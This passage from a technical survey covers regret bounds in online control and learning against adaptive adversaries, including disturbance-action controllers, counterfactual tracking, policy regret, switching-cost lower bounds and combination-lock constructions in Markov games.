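The real loss differs from f̃_t(z_t) because the older lists differed from z_t. One step moves the weights by at most ηG, so the list from j rounds ago is at most jηG from z_t. If moving any one list changes the loss by at most L times the distance moved, the gap is at most LηG(1 + 2 + … + H) ≤ ηLGH². Over T rounds, this adds at most ηLGH²T to the regret.

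Two small errors remain. f_t ignores the effect that lists used more than H rounds ago still have on the state, and a list of H weights only approximates the best gain. Both errors shrink as (1 − γ)^H, so with H of order (ln T)/γ they add at most a constant over T rounds. Choosing η proportional to 1/√T balances the other terms, and Agarwal and colleagues obtain regret of order √T ln T.

With D = G = L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound without memory is 100. With H = 14, the argument above gives 1,982. Much of the increase comes from treating all 14 old lists as equally important. If the effect of a list halves every round, the sum 1 + 2 + … + H becomes 0.5 + 2(0.25) + 3(0.125) + …, which never exceeds 2, and the bound falls to 224. A long memory therefore need not make the bound large if the oldest lists have little effect.

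### Faster rates for curved costs

Square-root regret is the best possible for general convex costs, but a quadratic cost such as x² + u² is almost flat near its minimum, so small mistakes there add very little to it. Foster and Simchowitz (2020) use this flatness in *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control*, where the learner knows A, B and a fixed quadratic cost.

They start from a controller that knows all future disturbances. In the system x′ = x + u + w with cost x² + u², far from the end of the game, its input is

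u_t = −0.618x_t − q_t, where q_t = 0.618(w_t + 0.382w_{t+1} + 0.146w_{t+2} + …)

The gain of 0.618 is the same as in the game without an adversary, and the disturbances affect only q_t. If a learner uses this gain but replaces q_t with a guess q, the extra cost is 2.618(q − q_t)², whatever state it is in. Its total cost therefore exceeds that of the all-knowing controller by 2.618 times its total squared guessing error, so the learner only has to forecast q_t from past disturbances.

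This is the performance-difference identity from MDPs with the roles reversed. Even-Dar and colleagues used the action values of the learner's policy on the states that the other policy visits. Foster and Simchowitz instead use the values of the best possible policy on the states that the learner visits, so their method does not require the learner to change its weights slowly.

The learner cannot check its guess of q_t immediately, because q_t depends on future disturbances. Those far in the future have little effect, so a delay h of order ln T is enough. The algorithm runs h + 1 copies of a forecasting method in rotation, and each copy learns the result of its last guess before it makes another. Forecasting with squared error has logarithmic regret, and the complete algorithm has regret of order (ln T)³ against stable linear controllers, even if the disturbances depend on its past inputs.

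The improvement appears only after many rounds. Ignoring constants, (ln T)³ falls below √T ln T after about 5,500 rounds and below √T after about 24 million. The bound also has large constants, including the eleventh power of a number that is 1.618 in this simple example, which is a factor of 199.

*Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (Simchowitz, 2020) extends the result to changing costs that are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The regret bound is a power of ln T. The bound also holds for learners that see only noisy measurements of part of the state.

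Simchowitz had to analyze memory differently to get this rate. Suppose the loss is (v_t − εz)², where v_t is 1 or −1 and ε is small. The loss is strongly convex in the product εz but almost flat in z, so a learner must move z a long way to change the loss much. Simchowitz proves that, for such losses, no analysis that adds ordinary regret to the distance moved can give a bound below order T^(1/3). His algorithm instead keeps movement small in the directions that affect the inputs.

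### When A and B are unknown

A learner that does not know A and B cannot recover the disturbances. Hazan and colleagues obtain their T^(2/3) bound by spending the first T^(2/3) rounds or so on experiments. The learner applies the stabilising gain K that it starts with and adds a random input r_t, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one dimension, the next state is

x_{t+1} = (a − bK)x_t + b r_t + w_t

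The learner multiplies each next state x_{t+1} by r_t and averages the products. The random input r_t is independent of x_t and w_t, so the terms containing them average out to zero. Because r_t² is always 1, the average approaches b. Similarly, the average of x_{t+2}r_t approaches (a − bK)b, and dividing this average by the first gives an estimate of a − bK.

Ordinary least squares can misestimate the dynamics when disturbances are arbitrary. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + w and the disturbance w is always 1. The state settles at 2, so regressing the next state on the current one, with no constant term, gives a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5. Random inputs avoid this error if the adversary is oblivious.

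After the experiments, the learner treats its estimates â and b̂ as correct and calculates

ŵ_t = x_{t+1} − âx_t − b̂u_t

The disturbances ŵ_t include the effect of estimation errors as well as the true disturbances. With ŵ_t as its disturbances, the estimated system would have reached exactly the actual states, so Hazan and colleagues can apply Agarwal and colleagues' theorem to it. The estimation errors make ŵ_t depend on the learner's own inputs, but the theorem allows adaptive disturbances.

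With N experiments, the error in the estimates is of order 1/√N, and each later round adds an extra cost proportional to this error. Over a million rounds, 10,000 experiments leave an error of about 0.01, which adds about 10,000 to the total cost, the same order as the cost of the experiments. Balancing these two costs gives the rate T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

For strongly convex costs, Simchowitz proves that an estimation error of ε adds only about ε² to the regret per round. If a thousand of a million rounds are used for experiments, ε² falls to about 0.001, and the remaining rounds add about 1,000 to the regret. Regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and Simchowitz cite proofs that logarithmic regret is impossible when A and B are unknown, even with independent Gaussian disturbances. The best possible rate for those disturbances is √T, so with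 strongly convex costs, replacing random noise with an oblivious adversary doesn't worsen the rate at which regret grows.

Both algorithms need a stabilising gain in advance. Chen and Hazan (2021), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, remove this assumption for controllable systems. Their bound adds a one-time cost, exponential in the size of the system, to the T^(2/3) term. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential cost, even without disturbances, because the unknown system may drive the state very far before the learner knows how to stop it.

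### Following trajectories that never happened

In a disturbance-action policy, the term −Kx_t helps represent the benchmark controllers and removes the remaining effect of old weights from the state. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) separates these two functions, so the benchmark can include any policies the learner can simulate, even nonlinear ones learned from data.

The method assumes that A and B are known. The learner simulates every benchmark policy on the disturbances that have occurred, which gives the state and input that each policy would have reached by now. An online learning algorithm such as Hedge chooses one of these trajectories, or a weighted average of them, as a *reference*. If the reference has state x̄_t and input ū_t, the actual input is

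u_t = ū_t + ψ(x_t − x̄_t)

where ψ is a *corrective law* that steers the actual state towards the reference.

For example, let x′ = x + u + w with a constant disturbance w = 1. A controller with gain 0.5 settles at a state of 2 and one with gain 1.5 at 0.667, and both then apply an input of −1. Suppose the learner has been following the first controller and switches to the second. Its state is still 2, which is 1.333 above the new reference. With the corrective law ψ(e) = −e, it applies −1 − 1.333 = −2.333, and the next state is 2 − 2.333 + 1 = 0.667, the new reference. If it had instead applied the gain of 1.5 directly to its state, it would have overshot to 0 and then approached 0.667 in ever smaller swings.

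Let e_t be the gap between the actual state and the reference, and v_t = ψ(e_t) the correction. When the learner changes its reference, let δ_{t+1} be the difference between the next states of the old and new references. Then

e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Bv_t + δ_{t+1}

The disturbance w_t cancels out of the gap between the actual state and the reference because it moves both by the same amount. The gap therefore comes only from the learner's changes of reference, which the learner can keep small.

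Xu charges each change a *recovery cost* V(δ). This is the total distance of the state and input from the reference, added up over the rounds it takes to close the gap δ if no other change follows. In the example, a gap of δ puts both the state and the input off by |δ| for one round, so V(δ) = √2|δ|, or 1.886 for the switch above. In general, V must be a norm that satisfies

‖(e, ψ(e))‖ + V(Ae + Bψ(e)) ≤ V(e)

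In words, the present deviation plus the cost of removing what is left of the gap cannot exceed the price of the whole gap. Because V is a norm, a new gap on top of an old one costs no more than the two separately. Each round therefore satisfies

‖(e_t, v_t)‖ + V(e_{t+1}) ≤ V(e_t) + V(δ_{t+1})

and adding up the rounds cancels the V(e_t) terms, since the first gap is zero. The total deviation is at most the sum of the recovery costs. If a deviation of 1 changes the cost by at most L, it follows that

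control regret ≤ regret of the online learner + L Σ V(δ_{t+1})

This inequality, Xu's reduction, turns control into a problem with no state, in which the learner is penalized for changing its decision. The penalty accounts for the effects of past decisions, and the learner can calculate it before making a new one.

### Rates for general policies

For N policies, Xu uses Hedge and follows the average of the N trajectories, weighted by Hedge's probabilities. The average is a possible trajectory because the system is linear, and its cost is at most the average of the policies' costs because the costs are convex. Hedge changes its probabilities slowly, so the reference moves little and the recovery costs stay small. The regret is at most

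L√(2T D D_V ln N)

where D limits the distance between any two policies' states and inputs in the same round, and D_V also includes the recovery cost of the gap between their next states.

For the earlier gains of 0.5 and 1.5, with cost |x| and any disturbances of size at most 1, L = 1, D is at most 2.98 and D_V is at most 4.87, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 450. Under a constant push, the total cost of using the worse gain for all those rounds would be over 13,000 higher than that of using the better one. With 1,000 policies no further apart than these two, the regret is at most about 1,420. Xu proves that no algorithm can improve the dependence on T and N in the worst case. Bhatia and Sridharan's theory of online learning with dynamics covers more kinds of systems, but Xu gives a problem with two policies where their bound is linear in T even though regret of order √T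 is achievable.

The method also works on some systems that no controller can stabilise. One example is ten water tanks connected by pumps, with rain as the disturbance. The pumps can move water between the tanks but cannot change the total. A stability assumption would exclude this system. But the total at any time is the same under every policy, so two references can differ only in how the water is distributed. The cost of closing a gap of size 1 between them is at most 1.05 if pumps connect every pair of tanks, and at most 3.35 if the tanks form a chain.

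The table gives the rates for three benchmark classes, up to constants. These rates hold when L, the size of the disturbances, the recovery costs and the distances between the N policies are all bounded.

| Benchmark policies | Convex costs | Strongly convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| N arbitrary policies | √(T ln N) | ln N |
| All linear responses of limited total size | √(T ln T) | no better than √(T ln T) |
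| Stable linear gains, n states and k inputs | √(nT)/γ | nk ln T |

In the first row, strong convexity makes the regret independent of T. If two policies have states of 0 and 2 and the cost is x², the average of their costs is 2, but the state halfway between them has a cost of only 1. The learner gains this difference by following the average trajectory. The further apart the policies are, the more it gains, and Xu proves that the gain is large enough to offset the losses from both learning and recovery.

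The second row concerns *disturbance responses*, which describe how much a disturbance affects the state and input one round later, two rounds later, and so on. The benchmark contains every response whose total difference from a given baseline is at most R. The effects need not die away at any particular rate, so a policy may react to each disturbance exactly 500 rounds later. A learner with 109 weights could not represent that policy. Xu's learner keeps a coefficient for each of the T − 1 possible delays and solves an optimisation problem over all of them in every round.

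The factor √(ln T) arises because the delays that matter are unknown, much as √(ln N) arises in Hedge's regret bound because the best expert is unknown. For the system x′ = u + w, with L, R and the disturbance limit all equal to 1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 1,500. Strong convexity does not remove the factor, and Xu proves that it is unavoidable even in this system, which recovers from any gap in one step.

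Xu improves the dependence on γ for stable linear gains, the benchmark in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem. With quadratic costs, their bound grows as γ^(−5.5), while Xu's analysis of a version of the disturbance-action method gives a bound that grows as γ^(−2.5). At γ = 0.1, the second bound is about 1,000 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some dependence on γ is unavoidable, because different policies can lead to states that are far apart when disturbances die out slowly. For example, under a constant disturbance w = 1, the system x′ = u + w stays at 1 with no control but settles at 10 under the policy u = 0.9x, for which γ = 0.1.

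The logarithmic rate for gains is less useful in practice because Xu obtains it by running Hedge on a fine grid of gain matrices. With four states and two inputs, each matrix has eight entries, so even 300 values per entry would give more than 10^19 controllers to simulate.

### No algorithm can do much better

An algorithm does not have to follow any of the benchmark trajectories. It could apply inputs that none of the policies would choose, and perhaps do much better. Xu proves a converse that rules this out. Let R_control be the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the control problem, and R_switching the same for the problem in which a learner pays to change references. Then

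R_control ≤ R_switching ≤ C × R_control

where C depends on A, B and the way of measuring distance, but not on T or the benchmark policies. For x′ = x + u + w, C is at most 5.4. Sublinear regret is therefore possible in the control problem exactly when it is possible in the switching problem.

To prove the second inequality, Xu turns any control algorithm into a learner for the switching problem. The learner simulates the algorithm and, in each round, picks the reference closest to the algorithm's state and input. If the algorithm moved far from every reference, changing references would incur a large cost. The learner therefore gives the algorithm modified costs, which include a penalty proportional to its distance from the nearest reference. The benchmark policies incur no penalty because they are references themselves. An algorithm with low regret on the modified costs cannot stay far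 from the references for long, so the cost of the references the learner picks can't be much higher than the algorithm's own cost.

This argument requires unlimited inputs and convex costs whose slope is at most L everywhere, which excludes quadratic costs. The benchmark policies must not react to past cost functions, since the penalty would otherwise change what they do. A nearest reference must also exist in every round, as it does for any finite set of policies. The upper bounds allow benchmark policies that react to costs, and they need the slope limit only in the region that the trajectories visit.

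The converse does not establish how hard a particular switching problem is, and the learner in its proof may be impractical to run. Xu reports that ChatGPT helped complete details of the proofs. The reduction is short enough to check by hand, but the converse takes more work to check.

### Limits of the benchmark and the model

Every positive theorem must restrict its benchmark, because no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against the best sequence of inputs in hindsight. Suppose the cost is |u − s_t|, where u is the learner's input and a coin toss sets s_t to 1 or −1 after the learner has acted. Every learner has an expected cost of at least 1 per round, but the sequence of inputs that matches every toss has zero cost, so expected regret grows at least linearly with the number of rounds.

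*Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the restriction by letting the benchmark change its weights during the game. If P is the total distance the weights move, the regret bound is of order √(T(1 + P)), up to logarithms, and the learner does not need to know P. If the weights move by a distance of 1 on 99 occasions, the bound is ten times as large as for fixed weights. If they move that far in every round, the bound is linear in T, as it must be given the coin example.

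The assumption of linear dynamics is harder to remove. Under x′ = x², states of 1 and −1 both move to 1, but their average, 0, stays at 0. The average of two possible trajectories may therefore be impossible to follow, so Hedge can't blend policies as it does in Xu's method. Limits on the inputs cause a similar problem, since a heater already at full power cannot make a further correction. Unknown dynamics also make it harder to compete with general benchmarks. Xu cites an algorithm by Li, Preiss and colleagues that competes with N arbitrary policies on an unknown system, using only the costs it incurs. Its regret is of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3), plus a term for policies that destabilise the system.

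One could treat a mildly nonlinear system as linear and count the modelling error as part of the disturbance. The upper bounds for known systems still hold if the disturbances stay bounded, because they allow for an adversary that reacts to the learner's past inputs. But these are bounds on external regret, which is misleading when the disturbance is a modelling error.

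## Impossibility proofs: environments that react to the learner's past

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose the learner plays this game repeatedly against *tit-for-tat*, an opponent that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

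Against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 over 100 rounds. To find its external regret, hold the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned 3, so defecting was the best fixed action and the regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300, almost 2 more per round.

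In this game, low external regret even rules out a good result. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so each cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret against constant defection. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound for two actions with payoffs between 0 and 5 is 294, so Hedge cooperates at most 294 times on average. Each cooperation lowers the learner's current payoff by at least 1 and raises its next payoff by at most 4, so Hedge's expected total is at most about 10,900, compared with 30,000 for constant cooperation.

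Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its external regret either by lowering its own loss or by provoking the opponent into moves that make every alternative look bad. De Farias and Megiddo had already warned in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003) that standard expert algorithms match the best expert only on a fixed sequence of environment states.

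### A first move that the learner cannot undo

To define policy regret exactly, let the loss in round t depend on everything the learner has done so far, and write it as ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_t). An adaptive adversary is then a list of such functions. Policy regret is

E[Σ_t ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_t)] − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a, …, a)

The alternative action a replaces the learner's action in every round, so the adversary reacts to a from the start. External regret replaces only the last action, A_t. The two comparisons are equivalent against an oblivious adversary.

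Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it can find an action y that the learner plays first with some probability p > 0. All losses in round 1 are 0. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing any other action would have given a loss of 0, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1). External regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

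With 10 actions, the learner must play some action first with probability at least 1/10, so the adversary can force a policy regret of about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. A harsher adversary spares only the action the learner is least likely to play first, which raises the regret to about 9,000. Full information does not help, because the losses in round 1 reveal nothing and the learner cannot change its first action afterward.

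A less contrived adversary can also defeat Exp3. It runs its own copy of Exp3 on the learner's history and sets each action's loss to the probability with which that copy would now play it. Arora and colleagues report that Exp3's probabilities then become uniform. With 10 actions, Exp3 therefore loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. The total loss of a player that sticks to one action grows sublinearly, because the adversary's copy would shift probability away from that action.

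Irreversible mistakes cause the same problem even without an opponent. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that starts it and one that destroys it, and the learner does not know which is which. For at least one of the two possible machines, the learner's first press destroys it with probability at least 1/2, and the loss lasts for the rest of the game. Realizability does not prevent this, since one of the learner's two hypotheses is true. The positive results for MDPs and linear systems avoided this problem by assuming episodes that reset, policies that mix, or a controller that keeps the system stable.

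### Environments that forgive mistakes

Early work on reactive environments assumed that the learner could recover from a bad move. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) gives a method that eventually performs as well as the best available expert, under a special definition of the value a learner can hope to learn for each expert. According to Arora and colleagues, the analysis in this line of work assumes that the learner can, at any point in the game, estimate the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough. This assumption fails against the adversary that punishes the first action forever, because after a bad first move every action appears to have a loss of 1.

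In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) studied how forgiving an environment must be for learning to be possible. Their learner has a countable list of environments that includes the true one, and it tries to maximize its long-run average reward, defined as the highest level that the running average keeps returning to. An environment may depend on the whole history of play. It is *recoverable* if the best long-run average remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. Ryabko and Hutter prove that, under this condition, a learner's running average can come arbitrarily close to the best level infinitely often, though it may fall in between.

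To stay close to the best average reward, the learner needs to recover quickly from bad moves. Suppose a player makes k bad moves and then finds out which environment it is in. In a *value-stable* environment, the reward it loses from then on, compared with someone who played well from the start, grows more slowly than k. An MDP with finitely many states is value-stable if some policy visits every state infinitely often. For any countable list of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a learner that achieves the best average reward in each. The learner acts on one hypothesis about its environment and occasionally tests others under which it could earn more reward, making each test longer than the last.

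They also give an example in which slow recovery makes learning impossible. Action a always pays 1. In the first environment, b always pays 0. In the others, each with a different s, b pays 2 once the learner has played a at least s times and its longest run of b exceeds the number of times it has played a. After playing a 1,000 times, the learner must play b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether b will start paying. If b doesn't, the learner's average falls to about 0.5. This test rules out only values of s up to 1,000, so the learner must keep running longer tests. In the first environment, its average therefore drops to about 0.5 again and again, although always playing a would give 1.

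When mistakes can be permanent, Ryabko and Hutter lower the target to the average reward that is still attainable after any sequence of actions, and they give conditions under which a learner can achieve it. For the two-button machine, this target is the average reward from a destroyed machine. Their theorems are also asymptotic and give no bound on how many rounds learning takes.

### Playing each action in blocks

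Against an m-memory-bounded adversary, a mistake stops affecting the learner's losses after m rounds, which allows explicit regret rates. Tit-for-tat has m = 1. Arora and colleagues' method divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, plays one action throughout each block, and gives a bandit algorithm only the block's average loss.

Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 47 rounds, a block of cooperation after a block of defection earns 0 once and then 3 in each of the other 46 rounds, an average of 2.94. A block of defection after a block of cooperation earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 46 rounds, an average of 1.09. The payoffs the algorithm observes are now higher for cooperation.

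The proof adds up three costs. Let R(J) bound the bandit algorithm's external regret over J rounds.

1. The algorithm experiences T/τ blocks as rounds. Each represents τ real rounds, so its regret adds at most τR(T/τ).
2. External regret compares the learner with an action that starts each block after the learner's own earlier actions. The loss can differ from that of constant play only in the first m rounds of a block, by at most 1 each time. This adds at most mT/τ.
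3. Fewer than τ rounds may be left over at the end, which adds at most τ.

For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use R(J) = √(7JN ln N). Policy regret is then at most

√(7TτN ln N) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks give Exp3 fewer chances to learn, while shorter blocks spend more of the game in transition. With τ = T^(1/3)/(7N ln N)^(1/3), both costs are of order T^(2/3), and the bound is

(m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

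plus smaller terms. For tit-for-tat over a million rounds, this gives blocks of 47 rounds and a policy regret of at most about 213,000 in payoffs. The learner therefore averages at least 2.79 a round.

The learner does not need to know m, but the theorem applies only if blocks are longer than m. If the learner has two actions and the opponent remembers 100 rounds, the recommended blocks exceed 100 rounds only if the game lasts at least about 10 million. A learner that knows m can choose longer blocks and leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. Its bound then grows with m^(1/3) instead of m + 1.

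### Why bandit feedback makes switching expensive

Arora and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that it is, up to logarithmic factors, even for a simple adversary with a memory of one round. This adversary fixes a table of losses in advance, and the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action.

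With full information, algorithms can achieve regret of order √(T ln N) while rarely changing their action, because the learner also sees the losses of actions it does not play. A bandit learner must switch actions to compare them. Dekel and colleagues construct losses for which a few switches reveal almost nothing. All actions share a base loss that varies randomly around 1/2, and one action, unknown to the learner, always has a loss ε lower than the others. When the learner sees a low loss, it cannot tell whether the action is good or the base happens to be low.

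It is difficult to choose how the base should vary. If it were drawn independently in each round, the learner could play one action for a long time, then another, and compare the averages, using only one switch per action. If it moved by a small random step each round, only the rounds around a switch would help the learner compare actions, but over a long game the base would drift outside the allowed range [0, 1]. Smaller steps would prevent this drift but would no longer hide ε.

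Dekel and colleagues' solution is a *multi-scale random walk*. The base in round t equals the base in an earlier round, called the parent of t, plus fresh noise. The parent's number is t with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Starting from round 180, the successive parents are 176, 160, 128 and 0, so the base in round 180 is the sum of only four noise terms. If the learner plays the same action in a round and in its parent, the difference in loss is pure noise, so it carries no information about which action is best. Over a million rounds, each base is the sum of at most 20 noise terms, and each switch between actions separates at most 20 rounds from their parents.

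Each switch therefore provides only a few noisy comparisons. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better action, and it pays for each of them. If it does not find that action, it loses about εT. The adversary sets ε to about T^(−1/3), which makes both costs about T^(2/3). The full lower bound is

N^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T)

This bound's constants are so weak that, with two actions, it exceeds the older bandit lower bound of √(TN)/20 only after about 400 trillion rounds. It matters because of its rate, which establishes what Dekel and colleagues call the first clear gap in T between bandit feedback and full information.

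It also follows that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with regret of order √T, such as Exp3, to switch actions on the order of T times in T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Dekel and colleagues also turn the problem into an MDP whose state is the learner's previous action, which gives the T^(2/3) lower bound for continuing play with adversarial losses.

### Opponents that react to a whole policy

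In a Markov game, the opponent may react to the learner's policy as well as to its individual actions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study K episodes in which the opponent chooses its policy after seeing the learner's. They count the opponent's memory differently from the bandit papers. With a memory of 0, the opponent ignores the learner's policies, and with a memory of 1 it reacts only to the policy for the current episode.

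If the opponent's memory is unlimited, it can choose its behaviour forever according to the learner's first policy, so policy regret is again linear. Limiting the memory is not enough. Suppose the opponent has no memory but may switch arbitrarily among L policies from one episode to the next. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can be at least of order

√(K(SA/L)^L)

in a game with SA + S states and A actions for the learner. With S = 20, A = 2 and L = 10, the game has only 60 states. Ignoring constants, the learner still needs about a million episodes before its average shortfall falls below 1. Regret remains sublinear in K, but the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with L. The opponent here is oblivious, so external regret is just as large. The difficulty comes from transitions that change between episodes, as in a combination lock whose correct sequence the learner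 has to guess.

Now suppose that the opponent follows a fixed rule and reacts only to the current policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct a game in which one secret policy works like a password. If the learner uses exactly that policy, the opponent makes a move that gives the learner a reward of 1 in the last step. Any other policy earns 0. A failed attempt only rules out one policy, so regret is at least of order

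min(K, number of policies)

With three states, five steps and two actions, the learner has 2^15 = 32,768 deterministic policies. Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode would not help the learner, because the opponent's response to one policy gives no information about its response to another.

To distinguish all 32,768 policies, the opponent in this proof must know what the learner would do in states that never occur. This is because the game always passes through the same sequence of states, where the learner's actions can differ in only 2^5 = 32 ways. The opponent could plausibly have this knowledge if it can read the learner's program, but not if it can only watch the learner play. The number of possible action sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

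Nguyen-Tang and Arora restore efficient learning by requiring the opponent to be *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. In the example, the learner then has at most 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 responses to learn instead of 32,768. For a memory of 1, their algorithm has policy regret of order √K. If the opponent in the example also has two actions, the bound is about 0.28 per episode after a million episodes, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. For longer memories, another algorithm that rarely changes policy also achieves order √K, but its bound is worse if some states can be reached only with very low probability.

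The argument that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent is doubtful in a game with more than one step, because a good response depends on what the learner will do later. For example, a night operator who wants to raise the owner's costs might wear out the machine tonight only if the owner will not repair it tomorrow. The operator would then respond differently tonight to two owner policies that agree today but differ tomorrow, which consistency does not allow.

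The √K rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound for switching costs. In the proof of that bound, the base loss keeps changing, so the learner cannot compare an action it plays now with one it played long ago. Here the game and the opponent's rule stay fixed, so once the opponent has adjusted to a policy, the learner can keep playing that policy and average the results.

### When the learner cannot see the state

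Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the √K rate to games in which each player sees only signals about the state. Up to logarithms, the bound on policy regret is

H√(β d K) + mH

where m is the opponent's memory and β measures the uncertainty in fitting the model. The number d is an *Eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies whose results the learner could not have predicted from the earlier ones.

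The algorithm picks the most favourable model that fits the data and the best policy for that model. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes without recording the results, so that the opponent can adjust, and then starts collecting data. It keeps the policy for up to twice as many recorded episodes as the previous limit, but stops early if the new data contradict the model. Arora proves that this early-stopping test is necessary, because without it the algorithm can keep a bad policy for a constant fraction of the game.

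The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The opponent follows a fixed rule and remembers at most m policies.
- Its response changes smoothly. If two policies make the learner's next action look similar from the opponent's position, the opponent must respond similarly.
- A short run of the learner's signals is enough to distinguish different models of the game.
- Realizability holds for both the game and the opponent's rule, and no possible sequence of signals and actions is too improbable.

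The smoothness assumption allows small differences that strict consistency would forbid, but it still concerns only the learner's next action, so it too excludes an opponent that plans around the learner's later moves. Adversarial models were also supposed to make realizability unnecessary.

Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dK), so the dependence on d and K is optimal. The proof uses an ordinary bandit problem with visible states and an opponent that always makes the same move, so it does not show how much of the regret is due to memory or hidden states. The upper bound can be very large. For a game with three states, five steps, and two actions and three signals for each player, it falls below the trivial limit only after about 20 million episodes, if two signals are enough to distinguish models. This estimate ignores constants, logarithms and the terms for the opponent's rule.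 Planning is also hard, because finding the best policy with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, and so probably intractable in general, even when the learner knows the model.

The opponent's memory can also fade gradually. If the influence of each past policy shrinks by a factor γ per episode, as the effect of old disturbances does in a stable linear system, the learner can wait until little of it remains. Arora's algorithm waits about ln(2K)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change of policy, or about 145 episodes when γ = 0.9 and K, the total number of episodes, is one million. The wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 the opponent never forgets, and it can again punish the learner for its first policy in every later episode.

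## Impossibility proofs: adversarial transitions

An oblivious adversary, which does not react to the learner, can make learning impossible by changing the transition probabilities between episodes, even if each step has only two possible states. Tian and colleagues prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. Their lower bound contradicts Yu and Sra's claim of √K regret.

### The combination lock

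In a slightly simplified version of the game, each episode has H steps and the learner starts in room 0, which counts as good. At every step it presses one of two buttons, numbered 0 and 1, and moves to one of two new rooms, also numbered 0 and 1. One of the new rooms is good and the other is bad. From a good room, the correct button leads to the next good room and the wrong button to the next bad one. From a bad room, both buttons lead to the next bad room. The only reward comes at the end, when the learner receives 1 with probability 1/2 in the good room or 1/4 in the bad one.

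The adversary first picks a fixed secret code of H binary digits, one per step. If a step's digit is 0, the correct button is the one with the same number as the room. If it is 1, the other button is correct. In every episode, the adversary also tosses a coin for each step to decide which of the two rooms at the next step is the good one. The learner does not see these tosses.

Suppose the code is 1, 0, 1 and the coins make rooms 0, 1 and 1 the good ones. The learner should press 1 in the starting room, which takes it to room 0. It should then press 0, which takes it to room 1, and press 0 again there. Pressing 0 at the start would have taken it through rooms 1, 0 and 0 whatever it did next. But the coins were equally likely to make 1, 0 and 0 the good rooms, so the learner cannot tell from the rooms whether its first press was correct.

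Whatever the learner does, the rooms it visits look like fair coin tosses. Only the final reward depends on the code, and a learner with 19 of 20 digits right does no better than one with none right. The rooms and buttons in an episode match exactly one code, so each episode tests one code, and the learner faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one of which is better than the rest. The policy that follows the code would have reached the good room in every episode, so it is the best fixed policy in hindsight.

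Let ε be the difference between the two rewards' probabilities. Distinguishing the right code from the others takes about 1/ε² tries of each, or 2^H/ε² episodes in total. Tian and colleagues set ε to √(2^H/K) or 1/4, whichever is smaller, so that K episodes are too few. The regret is then at least of order

min(√(2^H K), K)

With H = 20 and K = 10,000, the first term is 102,400 and the second is 10,000, so regret is linear in K. There are 1,048,576 codes, and even a learner that tries a new one every time has less than a 1% chance of finding the right one. Its expected regret is at least 2,476, compared with 2,500 if it never found the code. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take about 105 million episodes, and each additional step in the episode doubles that number.

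The lower bound cannot be much higher, because a bandit algorithm comes close to matching it. The algorithm keeps a weight for every policy and, after each episode, credits all the policies that would have pressed the same buttons in the same rooms. Like Exp3, it divides the reward by the probability of pressing those buttons. Its regret is at most √(2 · 2^H K ln|Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies. The lock has 39 combinations of step and room, so it has 2^39 deterministic policies. The regret is therefore at most about 7 times √(2^H K).

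The proof works only if the transitions change between episodes. If the coins fell the same way in every episode, the learner would have only 78 transitions to discover and could then plan a route to either final room.

Tian and colleagues turn the lock into a Markov game by letting an opponent control the transitions between rooms. Two of the opponent's four moves send the learner to a particular room whichever button it presses, and the other two let the button determine the room. The learner sees the rooms and rewards but not the opponent's moves. Since the opponent is oblivious, the lower bound applies to both external regret and policy regret. It also holds for learners whose choices depend on the whole episode so far.

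### Seeing the opponent's moves or its policy

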